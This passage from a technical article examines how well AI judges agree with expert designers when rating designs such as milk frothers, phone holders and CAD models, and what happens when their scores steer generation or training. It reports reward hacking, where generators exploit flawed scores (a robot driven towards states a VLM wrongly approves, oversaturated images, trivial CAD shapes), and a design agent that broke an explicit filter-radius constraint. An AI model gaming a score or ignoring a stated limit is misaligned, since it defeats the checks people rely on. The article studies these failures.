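| How often are the ratings identical? | Exact agreement | 0% | 20% |
| How much closer are they than chance? | Weighted kappa | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| How far apart are they on a typical stool? | Mean absolute error (MAE) | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Does the judge rate higher or lower overall? | Bland–Altman bias | −1.0 | 0 |
| Do they put the stools in the same order? | Spearman correlation | 1.00 | −1.00 |
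| Do they pick the same top two? | Top-set overlap | 1.00 | 0 |

The backwards judge has better exact agreement with the expert than the strict judge and has no bias, yet it would pick the two heaviest-looking stools. The strict judge would pick the right ones, and adding one point to each of its ratings would make them identical to the expert's. A Bland–Altman analysis also gives limits of agreement, which are the average difference ± 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. About 95% of the differences fall within these limits if they follow a bell curve. Top-set overlap is the number of designs in both top sets divided by the number in either. The judge and expert who each accepted ten stools, two of them the same, therefore have an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11.

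The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the designs:

ICC = σ²(designs) / (σ²(designs) + σ²(raters) + σ²(error)).

Here σ²(raters) is large if some raters are stricter than others. With two raters, the result is usually close to weighted kappa. Researchers also calculate an ICC for the average of a whole panel, which is higher because individual errors partly cancel out.

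Equivalence testing checks whether two sets of ratings have nearly the same average. An ordinary difference test can't establish this, because with only a few designs it may show no significant difference even if the judge is poor. In the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), the team first chooses a margin, the largest average difference it will accept, such as one point. The judge then passes if the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely between −1 and +1.

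### How much experts disagree

Researchers usually want an ICC of at least 0.7 for a panel's average, according to Edwards and colleagues, but panels that judge creative work often fall short. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters with five to ten years of industry experience scored teams' product proposals, and the ICC of their average was 0.44. The ICC of a single rater follows from that of k raters:

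ICC₁ = ICCₖ / (k − (k − 1) × ICCₖ).

For these four raters, the reliability of a single rater is 0.44 / (4 − 3 × 0.44), or about 0.16. At that level, a panel would need about 12 raters for the reliability of its average rating to reach 0.7.

Eight judges agreed even less in *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026). Four professors and four senior students rated 72 drawings, and the ICC of their average rating was 0.157 in one phase and 0.208 in the other. By the same formula, a single judge would have an ICC of 0.02 or 0.03. The researchers explained each criterion to the judges but didn't have them practise together or discuss example drawings, which may partly explain the low agreement. Mixing professors and students may also have contributed.

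Practice can't remove all disagreement, because some of it is a matter of taste. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) found that evaluators consistently agreed more on whether a design followed its prompt than on whether it looked appealing. Averaging several ratings works well if the experts differ through carelessness or chance. But if one expert likes slender steel and another likes pale wood, the stool with the highest average rating may be one that neither would choose.

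### Milk frothers and phone holders

The study by Edwards and colleagues (*Journal of Mechanical Design*, July 2026) is probably the most thorough comparison of AI judges with expert designers. In an earlier version from April 2025, they tested four judges and already reported expert-level agreement on some qualities. The published version includes five judges and two sets of sketches.

The larger set has 934 sketches of milk frothers. Two experts and three trained novices had rated each one from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The smaller set has 143 sketches of smartphone holders, which three experts had rated for uniqueness and "technical goodness", meaning how well the design suits 3D printing.

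One AI judge received only the sketch of the new design. Another received the design's written description and nine example descriptions with expert ratings. The other three received the description, the examples and the sketch, and differed only in the model: GPT-4o, o1 or o3. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Edwards and colleagues chose example designs that two experts had rated the same, with ratings spread evenly over the scale. They repeated everything three times with newly drawn examples. They set aside 50 frothers as possible examples and dropped incomplete records, which left about 875 frothers for testing.

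They compared every judge with each expert separately, using nine tests: weighted kappa, ICC, MAE, bias, width of the limits of agreement, TOST, Spearman correlation, a Wilcoxon test for differences and top-set overlap. For most of these, a judge passed if it came within 20% of the figure for two experts:

- judge–expert score ≥ 0.8 × expert–expert score, where higher is better
- judge–expert score ≤ 1.2 × expert–expert score, where lower is better

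The table gives the average number of tests passed out of nine, first against Expert 1 and then against Expert 2.

| Quality | o1 judge | o3 judge | Trained novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frothers: uniqueness | 7.3 / 8.7 | 7.7 / 7.0 | 5.0–9.0 / 3.0–9.0 |
| Frothers: drawing quality | 8.0 / 7.3 | 4.3 / 8.7 | 2.0–5.0 / 8.0 |
| Frothers: creativity | 4.0 / 5.7 | 4.0 / 7.0 | 3.0–4.0 / 4.0–5.0 |
| Frothers: usefulness | 2.7 / 1.3 | 3.7 / 1.7 | 1.0–3.3 / 1.0–2.0 |
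| Phone holders: uniqueness | 5.7 / 4.3 | 3.3 / 8.3 | none |
| Phone holders: technical goodness | 2.0 / 2.7 | 5.0 / 7.3 | none |

The judges did well at rating the uniqueness and drawing quality of frothers. Even the judge without examples passed 7.3 and 8 tests for drawing quality, presumably because a VLM can already recognise a neat drawing. Results for creativity were mixed, with o3's ratings close to Expert 2's but not to Expert 1's.

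Results were worst for usefulness, although the experts agreed on it most. This is partly because the pass mark rises with the experts' agreement, so the low counts don't prove that the judges' ratings were further from the experts' than they were for creativity. Edwards and colleagues also suggest that experts apply specialist knowledge that nine examples can't convey. The novices' equally poor results fit this explanation. So do the results for technical goodness, where a third expert passed all nine tests in every run, while o1 passed two or three. Usefulness and technical goodness probably matter more to a product team than drawing quality does.

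### Whether the judges are equivalent to experts

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a reasoning model given a few examples can be equivalent to an expert at rating some qualities, and that it sometimes agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. Their results for one creativity run show how much this conclusion depends on the definition of equivalence.

The two experts' kappa on creativity was only 0.24, so a judge needed just 0.19 to pass. The o3 judge had a kappa of 0.24 with Expert 2 and 0.15 with Expert 1. Its MAE with Expert 2 was 1.08, lower than the 1.26 between the experts. So o3 predicted Expert 2's ratings about as well as Expert 1 did, but Expert 1 predicted them poorly.

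The equivalence test is easier still to pass. Trained Novice 1 had a kappa of −0.01 and a Spearman correlation of −0.02 with Expert 1, so their ratings were unrelated. The average difference was −0.88 points, with limits of agreement 3.57 points either side. The calculation then goes as follows:

- standard deviation of the differences = 3.57 / 1.96 ≈ 1.82
- standard error of the average = 1.82 / √875 ≈ 0.062
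- 90% confidence interval = −0.88 ± 1.645 × 0.062, or about −0.98 to −0.78

The whole interval lies within the margin of ±1.0, so the novice passed. On individual sketches, however, the limits of agreement run from about −4.5 to +2.7, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 5. The novice also passed partly because the sample was large. With 100 sketches and the same mean and spread of rating differences, the interval would have been about −1.18 to −0.58, and the novice would have failed. Randomly shuffling Expert 1's ratings among the sketches would leave their average unchanged, and the shuffled ratings would pass too.

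Edwards and colleagues chose the one-point margin because the experts' MAE averaged 1.08 across the qualities and the scale has only whole numbers. But MAE describes the gap on a typical sketch, while TOST compares averages over hundreds of sketches, and those averages vary much less than ratings of single sketches. On creativity, the experts' averages were 0.20 points apart. Of the 16 comparisons in this run (eight raters, some novices and some AI judges, each against two experts), 13 passed with the one-point margin. With a half-point margin, only three would have passed, including o3 against Expert 2.

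They justify the 20% rule on the grounds that experts don't fully agree with each other, a finite sample adds chance variation, and most AI judges matched an expert less well than another expert did. A strict cut-off would have failed nearly every judge and hidden the differences between them. The rule makes sense for comparing AI judges, but a product team has to decide whether any of them is good enough to use.

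The number of tests passed also exaggerates the evidence. All 16 comparisons passed on top-set overlap and on the width of the limits of agreement, including the comparison with the novice whose ratings were unrelated to the expert's. Overlap was a weak test partly because the researchers averaged it over cut-offs from the top few percent upwards, and any two raters' top sets become more alike as the sets grow. Kappa and ICC were almost identical, so counting both counts the same evidence twice. Nobody passed the Wilcoxon test, which also found a significant difference between the two experts' ratings. Edwards and colleagues warn against relying on a single statistic and give the example of a novice who passed TOST for drawing quality but failed on kappa, ICC and Spearman correlation.

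o3's agreement also depended on the expert. For the uniqueness of phone holders, o3 passed an average of 8.33 tests against Expert 2 and 3.33 against Expert 1, who rated more strictly than the other two. In the first run, o3's average rating differed from Expert 1's by 1.19 points and from Expert 2's by 0.38. The Spearman correlations were closer together, at 0.43 and 0.55, so much of the disagreement with Expert 1 came from strictness, which a team can correct by subtracting a constant. The team would have to estimate a separate constant for each product, because o3 rated uniqueness higher than Expert 1 did for phone holders and lower for frothers.

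The choice of which two experts to use as the standard also made the phone-holder tests easier to pass. The researchers say they picked the pair with the highest raw agreement, which had a kappa of 0.42 on uniqueness, but Experts 2 and 3 had a kappa of 0.66. If that pair had set the standard, a judge would have needed a kappa of 0.53, and the only judge-expert pairing that reached this in the first run was o3 with Expert 2, at 0.55.

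Changing the judge's examples could change whether it appeared to agree with an expert. In three runs with different examples, the o1 judge passed eight, four and one of the nine tests against Expert 2 on phone-holder uniqueness. A team that had tried only the first set of examples would have concluded that the judge agreed well with this expert.

The study is good evidence that such a judge can replace a trained novice for rating uniqueness, but weaker evidence that it can replace an expert. On creativity, the judge at best agreed with one expert as well as another expert did, and the experts did not agree with each other very well.

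### Testing whether a judge could replace one expert

Another approach is to ask whether a panel would be worse off with the judge in place of one of its members. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set aside each rater in turn. For every item, they check whether the judge or the missing rater comes closer to the remaining raters, and a tie counts for both. The judge beats that rater if

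ρ(judge) > ρ(rater) − ε

by a statistically significant amount, where each ρ is the share of items on which that side is at least as close. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the judge. A judge that beats at least half of the raters passes. The method needs three or more raters and 50 to 100 items, so the frother study, with two experts, could not have used it.

The test needs the same people to rate every item, which is a problem if five designers each have time for only part of the sample. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement among the ratings before and after the replacement. It repeats this many times with resampled items. The judge passes if the results show that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%.

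Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each. Results depended heavily on the task, with every judge passing on one set of text ratings and none passing on four other datasets. These were general annotation tasks, so the percentages don't predict how often judges would pass when rating stools, but they show that a team can't assume its judge will pass.

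Both tests become unreliable when people hardly agree. Only one of the three pairs of raters in the mixed panel consists of two people, so a judge that answers at random reduces agreement to roughly a third of the human panel's level. For a panel with an agreement of 0.6, the loss is 0.4, far above the allowance of 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04. For a panel at 0.09, the loss is 0.06 and the allowance is 0.09, so the random judge can pass. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human agreement is 0.2 or above.

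A simpler version of this idea is to score the judge and a person against the same expert. *3D-DefectBench* (2026) did this for defects in generated 3D models, using a correlation for yes-or-no labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. On geometry, a second expert scored 0.519 and the best VLM scored 0.403. On surface texture, the figures were 0.312 and 0.206. Even the second expert fell well short of 1 because the task is difficult, so only the VLM's additional shortfall can be attributed to the judge.

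### Narrow and broad questions about CAD models

Agreement can be much higher on a narrow question. In *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and professional industrial designers each gave generated CAD models a pass or a fail. They agreed in 93.37% of cases. Both passed 30.84% of the models and both failed 62.53%, which gives a kappa of about 0.85. The designers still failed roughly one in ten of the models that GPT-5 passed.

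Here the designers and the judge mainly assessed whether a model matched a written instruction, so both had the same text to check against. Agreement still depended on which judge was used. Qwen-VL, an open model, agreed with the designers in 83.07% of cases. The designers' pass rate differed between the two comparisons, so the samples may not have been the same.

Agreement on pass or fail didn't guarantee the same ranking of systems. In a further check, ten people with professional design experience scored 30% of the test models, and Gong and colleagues report that the order of the systems stayed the same. But in their figures for instructions unlike those in the training data, the people scored Claude Opus 4.1, running the researchers' method, slightly higher than the researchers' own trained model (0.724 to 0.716), while GPT-5 scored the trained model higher (0.711 to 0.686).

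A broader question gave very different results. For *neuralCAD-Edit*, Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy (2026) collected 192 requests for changes to CAD models from ten professional designers, who typed, talked, pointed and drew as they would with a colleague. Another expert and three AI models then carried out each request. Five CAD experts rated every result from 1 to 7 on how well it followed the instruction and on the quality of the work. An edit counted as acceptable if its median rating was at least 5 on both scales. The three AI models also rated all the edits with the same rubric. The table shows the percentage of edits each evaluator accepted.

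| Who made the edit | CAD experts | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 78 | 45 | 99 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 30 | 93 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 73 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 15 | 64 | 53 |

As a judge, GPT-5.2 ranked the four editors in the same order as the experts did, but it put the gap between the human editor and the best AI model at 15 percentage points, compared with the experts' 53. Gemini 3 Pro also ranked them in the same order, but it accepted 93% of GPT-5.2's edits, while the experts accepted a quarter of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted more of its own edits than of GPT-5.2's. Newer models may be better judges.

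An AI judge can rank four editors correctly and still misjudge many individual edits, because its mistakes average out over 192 requests. Perrett and colleagues found that ratings by GPT-5.2, the best of the three AI judges, had only a limited correlation with the experts' ratings. Disagreement among the experts can't explain this, since the average of their five ratings had an ICC of 0.88, equivalent to about 0.59 for a single expert. Among the automatic measures, DINOv2 similarity followed the experts' ratings most closely. It compares pictures of an edit with pictures of the requester's own finished version, which a team working on a new design doesn't have.

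GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are closely related, so the difference between the two studies probably comes more from the question than from the judge. Other results fit this pattern. The five annotators who checked CADTests answered one yes-or-no question about stated requirements, and the tests predicted their verdicts fairly well. Stewart and colleagues report that in the phone-stand study, where the goal was a tree-like look, the AI judge's kappa with reviewers was 0.12–0.16 for one set of designs and around zero for the other.

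### A validation protocol

The café team can validate its judge in a few days. It should start by writing down how it will use the scores, because that determines which statistics matter. If the judge only shortlists stools for the owner, the team needs to measure top-set overlap at the size of the shortlist and estimate how many good stools the judge misses. If the judge rejects any stool that scores below 3, its strictness matters too, so the team should also check its bias.

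The sample should come from the stools that the judge will score and include some from every generator. About 100 designs is a reasonable minimum. In simulations where the judge was better than the human raters, Omar and colleagues' test correctly accepted it 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Yes-or-no ratings require more items than graded ones.

The sample also needs enough rejected designs. Suppose the judge accepts 40 of 400 stools, and the experts rate all 40 plus 60 of the 360 it rejected. They like 28 of the accepted stools and 6 of the rejected ones. In this sample, the judge accepted 28 of the 34 stools the experts liked, or 82%. But each rejected stool in the sample represents six in the pool, so the judge probably rejected about 36 good stools and accepted only 28 of 64, or 44%. With just 60 rejected stools in the sample, the number of good stools missed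 could plausibly be from 15 to 75, so it would be sensible to rate more of the rejected ones.

At least three people should rate every stool. They should first practise on a few examples together and discuss where they disagree, then rate alone, in random order, without knowing the judge's score or which generator made the stool. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) had two professional designers check AI judges of visual design projects, and did not count the first five items, which were a warm-up. To rate "feels sturdy", people need prototypes to sit on.

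The team should fix its thresholds before anyone sees the results. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* required a kappa of at least 0.60 and exact agreement of at least 85%. Its judge of whether two images show the same object reached a kappa of 0.887 and exact agreement of 93.9%. These figures exclude the few pairs on which the designers disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

Agreement among the experts also needs a threshold. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), which assessed written answers, set it at 0.80 for one question and 0.667 for another. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the researchers drew no conclusion about whether the judge was adequate, even though the judge had beaten all three experts in the replacement test of Calderon and colleagues. If the café's experts fall short of the threshold on "looks light", the team should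 find out why. If the criterion is vague, it needs rewriting. If the experts have different tastes, the team can validate the judge against the owner, or against the customers whose opinion counts.

Agreement should be reported separately for each criterion, because a judge that is good at assessing uniqueness may be poor at assessing usefulness. Even separate scores can all reflect a single overall impression. In *VisionQ* (2026), where VLMs compared the outputs of computer vision methods, asking which output was better overall gave most of the same agreement as asking about a specific criterion. The café team can test for this by asking its judge which stool it prefers and checking whether the answers differ from those for lightness. The team should also check which judges a validation covers. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale*, designers checked the judges of object identity and visual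 consistency but not the one that scored design quality.

The team should also break down the judge's errors by generator and by score. The object-identity judge in *Design Anything, Design at Scale* found more matches than the designers did, by 2.9 percentage points for two systems and 14.3 for a third, which gave the third an unearned advantage. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, overall agreement was high, but both human raters gave a 5 to every answer that the judge had given a 4. That difference wouldn't matter with a pass mark of 3, but with a pass mark of 5 the judge would fail answers that both raters passed.

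Validation reduces the savings from using a judge. Edwards and colleagues estimate that an expert paid $200 an hour would charge $833 to rate 1,000 sketches at 15 seconds each, while nine expert ratings and the o1 model would cost about $181. Having three experts rate 100 sketches each for validation would add $250 and cut the saving from 78% to 48%. The percentage saved rises with the number of sketches, because the same validation can cover more designs.

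A validation applies to only one setup, so the team should repeat it after any change to the model version, prompt, rubric, rated examples or pictures, and when it moves to a different kind of product or a new generator. The o1 judge's results of eight, four and one show that new examples alone are reason enough to repeat the validation. Between full validations, the team can rerun a fixed set of 20 or 30 rated stools and repeat its probes for known faults. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) requires a judge to respond consistently to deliberate changes in a design as well as agree with people.

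## Steering design generation with a judge's score

Once a team has validated its judge, it can use the scores to pick the best of many designs, to guide revisions of a single design or to train the generator. If the judge overrates some stools and underrates others at random, the errors mostly cancel out in the average for the whole pool. But the top-scoring stool probably came first partly because the judge overrated it.

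### What selection gains

Suppose a generator produces 100 stools and the team takes the one with the highest score for "looks light". Each stool also has a true quality, which could be the average rating from a very large panel of experts. It helps to measure both in standard deviations from the pool's average. If score and quality are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and expected quality rises in a straight line with the score) and have a correlation of r, a stool with score s has an expected quality of r × s. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so

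expected gain in quality = 2.51 × r.

A stool picked using a judge with r = 0.26 is, on average, 0.65 standard deviations better than a random pick. A stool that far above the average is better than about 74% of the pool. With r = 0.5, the expected gain is 1.25 standard deviations, and a stool that far above the average is better than about 89% of the pool. The table gives the expected gain for other pool sizes.

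| Stools in the pool | r = 0.26 | r = 0.5 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.93 | 3.85 |

Even a weak judge is better than picking at random. But picking the best of 10,000 stools with a judge at r = 0.26 improves quality less than picking the best of 100 with a judge at r = 0.5, so improving the judge usually helps more than generating more designs. The winner's score also overstates its quality. With r = 0.26, the winner of 100 stools scores 2.51 standard deviations above the average but is only 0.65 better, so about three quarters of its lead is error.

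If the validation sample included stools that have since been removed for failing the must-have criteria, the correlation may be lower among the remaining stools, because the removed ones were easy to judge.

### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula fails if the judge occasionally makes an enormous error. Suppose r is 0.5 for ordinary stools, but 1% of the stools have a rendering fault, such as a seat missing from the picture, that raises the score by 6 standard deviations whatever the stool is like. Across a large pool, these faults lower the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.43, for which the formula predicts a gain of 1.08. But a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one faulty picture, and that stool will almost certainly get the highest score, so the real gain is about 0.55. The team may not detect the problem beforehand, since a validation sample of 100 stools has a 37%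 chance of containing no faulty pictures.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens in the limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as V + X, where V is the true quality and X an independent error, and accept only designs that score at least t. As t rises without limit,

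- if X has heavy tails and V much lighter ones, the average V of the accepted designs falls back to the average of the whole pool;
- if X has light enough tails and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted designs grows without limit.

An error has heavy tails if its extreme values are so common that e^(kx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every k > 0. A bell curve has light tails. When the error has heavy tails, a very high total of quality plus error nearly always comes from a huge error rather than from high quality and a moderate error, so a stricter threshold eventually yields no gain in quality.

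Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that score text, and the scores looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores. This is mildly reassuring for design judges, as is the fact that a judge limited to a scale of 0 to 10 can't make an error of 100 points. However, the researchers think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. It would fail for the stools if the judge kept raising its score as the legs got thinner, because its error would grow as the stool became less sturdy.

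The arithmetic also fails when the designs differ from those the team used to validate the judge. Choosing from a fixed pool limits this problem, but revision and training keep producing new kinds of design, and the score determines which kinds. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which a VLM judged whether a simulated robot had finished fitting a nut. Training rewarded the robot's control program when the VLM answered yes. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM had often answered yes too early, and training had steered the robot towards situations where this happened.

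### A judge in the revision loop

TO-Agents, which Stewart and colleagues published in May 2026, puts a judge inside a loop that redesigns structures. They tested it on a phone stand and on a cantilever beam, which is fixed at one end and carries a load. The designer describes the problem, and a topology optimisation program computes a first shape. After seeing it, the designer makes a single comment, asking for a more skeletal structure that branches like a tree. From then on, the system works without human input:

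1. A small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looks at six views of the shape and proposes new settings for the program. Nobody has told it what the settings do.
2. The program computes a new shape with those settings.
3. Gemma-3-27B, a model from another developer, acts as the judge. It scores the designs so far from 1 to 5 and gives reasons.
4. The first model receives the scores, reasons, pictures and earlier settings, with an instruction to start from the highest-scoring design.

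The researchers ran each task ten times, with four revisions per run. In six of the ten runs for each task, at least one design satisfied the designer. When they removed the pictures and the history of earlier attempts, only one of the ten phone-stand runs succeeded. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Because the researchers removed several things at once, the comparison does not show how much the judge's scores contributed.

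Four reviewers then scored the same designs using the judge's instructions. On the phone stands, the judge's kappa (agreement beyond chance) with the reviewers was 0.138, while kappas between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.24 to 0.58. On the beams, the judge's kappa was −0.062, slightly worse than chance, while the reviewers' ranged from 0.22 to 0.32. Most of the judge's scores (89%) were between 2 and 4, and it often gave a 3 to beams that the reviewers had given a 2.

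In one phone-stand run, the judge gave its highest score to a design that the designer rejected. This final shape had the most branches of the run, but it was disordered and lacked the hierarchy that the designer had pictured. The judge was prompted to score "perceived global structural complexity" and to reserve the top score for a dense branching network with several competing load paths. The prompt doesn't mention trees, and a tangle can meet its description, so the criterion was partly at fault.

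In another run, the model kept going further with a change that had raised the score. The penalty setting in the table makes half-filled cells inefficient, so the program has to make each cell either solid or empty.

| | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the space filled | 15% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Penalty | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
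| Judge's score | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | lower |

At first, removing material turned thick plates into branches. At 2%, so little material was left that the program could form only a few main members, and the score fell. The researchers call this overshooting, although they found the last design acceptable and counted the run as a success. The judge detected the decline in this run, but the run ended before the model could make another change.

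A single score also doesn't show which change was responsible for it. In a third phone-stand run, the model reduced the material and raised the penalty, both of which encourage branching. It also raised the filter radius, which sets the smallest feature size, on the mistaken grounds that this would make the members thinner. The score rose from 2 to 4. The model then treated the larger radius as part of the success and raised it twice more, and the score dropped to 3. It didn't reverse the change until the last revision.

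The model also broke an explicit instruction not to go below a filter radius of 1.5. In one beam run it proposed 1.0 and then 0.5, and its output acknowledged the rule only in the third revision. A phone-stand run also went down to 1.0. These runs contradict the claim in Stewart and colleagues' conclusion that the agents consistently respected the design constraints.

The researchers argue that, despite the low agreement, a judge can be unreliable on individual designs and still point the revisions in the right direction. The judge's average score was close to the reviewers' for both the phone stands (3.04 and 3.15) and the beams (3.00 and 2.97), and both averages rose over the revisions of the phone stands. The argument holds in principle, because selection gives some gain with any positive correlation. Generating only five designs per run also limits the effect of the judge's errors, since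 there are few chances for a design to be selected because of an unusually large one.

The evidence is much weaker for the beams. A judge that gave every beam a 3 would match the reviewers' average but provide no direction. The reviewers' scores rose over the revisions, while the judge's average went from about 3.3 to 3.1. Six beam runs succeeded anyway, which suggests that much of the success came from the first model's own knowledge of topology optimisation or from having several attempts. A run with the pictures and history but no judge would help to settle this. Both models are also small and well behind the best available in late 2026, so a newer judge might agree better with people.

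### A rising score from the lowest-ranked model

The LLMForge study, which de Curtò and colleagues published in July 2026, used a VLM's feedback on simple mechanical parts such as plates and brackets. Seven language models each wrote specifications for 97 parts and revised them up to three times. After each of the earlier rounds, the VLM looked at three views, scored how well the part matched the request and listed missing or wrong features. The revision prompt told the models to give this advice priority over the calculated feedback. The overall score combined five parts:

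overall = 0.20 × valid format + 0.10 × valid mesh + 0.20 × correct features + 0.30 × calculated visual checks + 0.20 × VLM score.

One model, INTELLECT, raised its average VLM score from 0.60 to 0.82 in two rounds, the steepest rise of any model. But it came last overall, scoring 0.401, and produced a valid mesh for only 28 of the 97 parts. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that its parts looked plausible in the pictures even though they failed the geometric checks.

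How the average was calculated may be another reason. INTELLECT's average VLM score for the whole study was 0.607. If the 69 failed parts had counted as zero, the average could not have exceeded 0.289, so they must have been left out or scored another way. If they were left out, a rising average may partly reflect a change in which parts were scored. As with averages of Chamfer distance, the remedy is to include every failed design, in this case with a score of zero.

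The VLM's comments seemed to help the better models. With calculated feedback alone, the top four models reached their best score in the first revision for 62–83% of the parts and then got worse. With the VLM's comments, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B reached their best score in the second revision for 53–55% of the parts and in the third for another 31–38%. However, the VLM's score made up a fifth of the total, so some of this improvement came from the VLM giving higher scores to designs that followed its comments.

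### Scores as rewards in training

Training goes further than selection because it changes the generator. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the generator makes several designs for the same request, and each receives a reward R. The training program then calculates

advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

and makes designs like those with a positive advantage more likely. Only differences within the group count, so a judge that is too strict by the same amount everywhere does no harm. But if the judge slightly prefers glossy renderings, the generator receives a push towards gloss in every group in which the designs differ in gloss, and over thousands of groups these small pushes add up.

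Text-to-CAD researchers have used several kinds of reward. *CAD-Judge* (2025) describes how CADFusion, an earlier system, used a VLM's assessments of rendered shapes to build pairs of better and worse designs for training. Other researchers reward geometric accuracy or successful use of CAD software, according to the overview in *RA-CAD* (2026).

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLCAD*, trained a separate reward model for this purpose. Their generator builds a part step by step in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program. People checked finished parts by eye against the target shape, and the researchers used records of successful and failed attempts to train a language model to classify attempts as successes or failures. Its input is the log of modelling steps, without images. The table shows how often this model and two general models were right. Hard cases have five or more parts.

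| Judge | Test cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| ToolCAD's reward model | 82.7% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, from pictures | 55.3% | 41.6% |

The VLM missed errors that hardly showed in the renderings but were visible in the log, such as a missing part or a cut in the wrong place. The trained model was still wrong about roughly a third of the hard cases. It was also not enough by itself, since performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the part of the reward that gave credit for each step the CAD software completed without an error.

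With both rewards, the success rate of a generator based on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 43.7% to 63.9%. Its shapes also became much closer to the reference shapes. Distance from the reference was not part of the reward, so the generator had learned more than how to get high scores from the reward model. Distance is a fair check here because the instructions specified coordinates and radii, so only one shape was correct. Gong, Wu and colleagues list the reward model's declining performance as a limitation of their system and think it contributed to unstable training on hard tasks.

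Rewards are harder to define for goals like "looks light", which several shapes can satisfy. For this reason, *ReCAD* (2025) uses both precise and abstract descriptions in the first stage of training but only precise ones in reinforcement learning. ToolCAD's good results therefore come from the kind of task that requires the least interpretation from a judge.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means optimising a score so far that it stops tracking the quality it was meant to measure. The early measurements of it come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They optimised text against the proxies by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. As optimisation increased, the proxy's score kept rising, while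 the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Researchers measure the amount of optimisation as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from what the generator would produce anyway. For picking the best of N, the usual figure is

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 3.6 for N = 100. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large K should be for a reward model trained on M comparisons. They treat the task as choosing among bell-curve qualities with limited information and prove that the gain can't exceed

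σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. For N = 100 and plenty of data, the limit is 2.69σ, not far above the 2.51σ that a perfect judge achieves.

Once K reaches the logarithm, further optimisation can't help and may do harm. Since K grows roughly as ln N, ten times as many comparisons justify at most about ten times as many candidates. The researchers' method of reaching the limit supports only about three times as many. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain grew very slowly with the data, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M fitted the results only slightly better than ln M (0.992 against 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit), so the slow growth is better established than the exact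 formula.

Studies of image generators show what over-optimisation looks like. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on one score at a time and tracked the others. A score based on people's preferences (HPS) led to vivid, oversaturated pictures. Scores for showing the requested objects led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. All of them led to structural faults such as distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs. GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, gave the larger version of the generator these scores:

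| Training | Match to prompt | Realism | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| On HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| On HPS and a check for faults | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPS made the pictures more appealing but less realistic. The loss of realism isn't inevitable, since in the smaller version realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the generator also added people who weren't in the prompts, because the reward model scored such pictures higher, and that it drifted towards an anime style. A generator of stool designs trained this way might also learn to add people to its images.

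Training on whether a CAD program runs can also go wrong. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConCAD* that this reward alone drives a generator towards trivial shapes such as a cube, whose program nearly always runs. The café team would notice a cube, but might not notice that its generator had stopped proposing stools with crossbars because their programs failed more often.

### Safeguards inside the loop

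A rule that must never be broken belongs in code. In TO-Agents, one line between the model and the solver would have been enough:

filter radius = max(proposed radius, 1.5).

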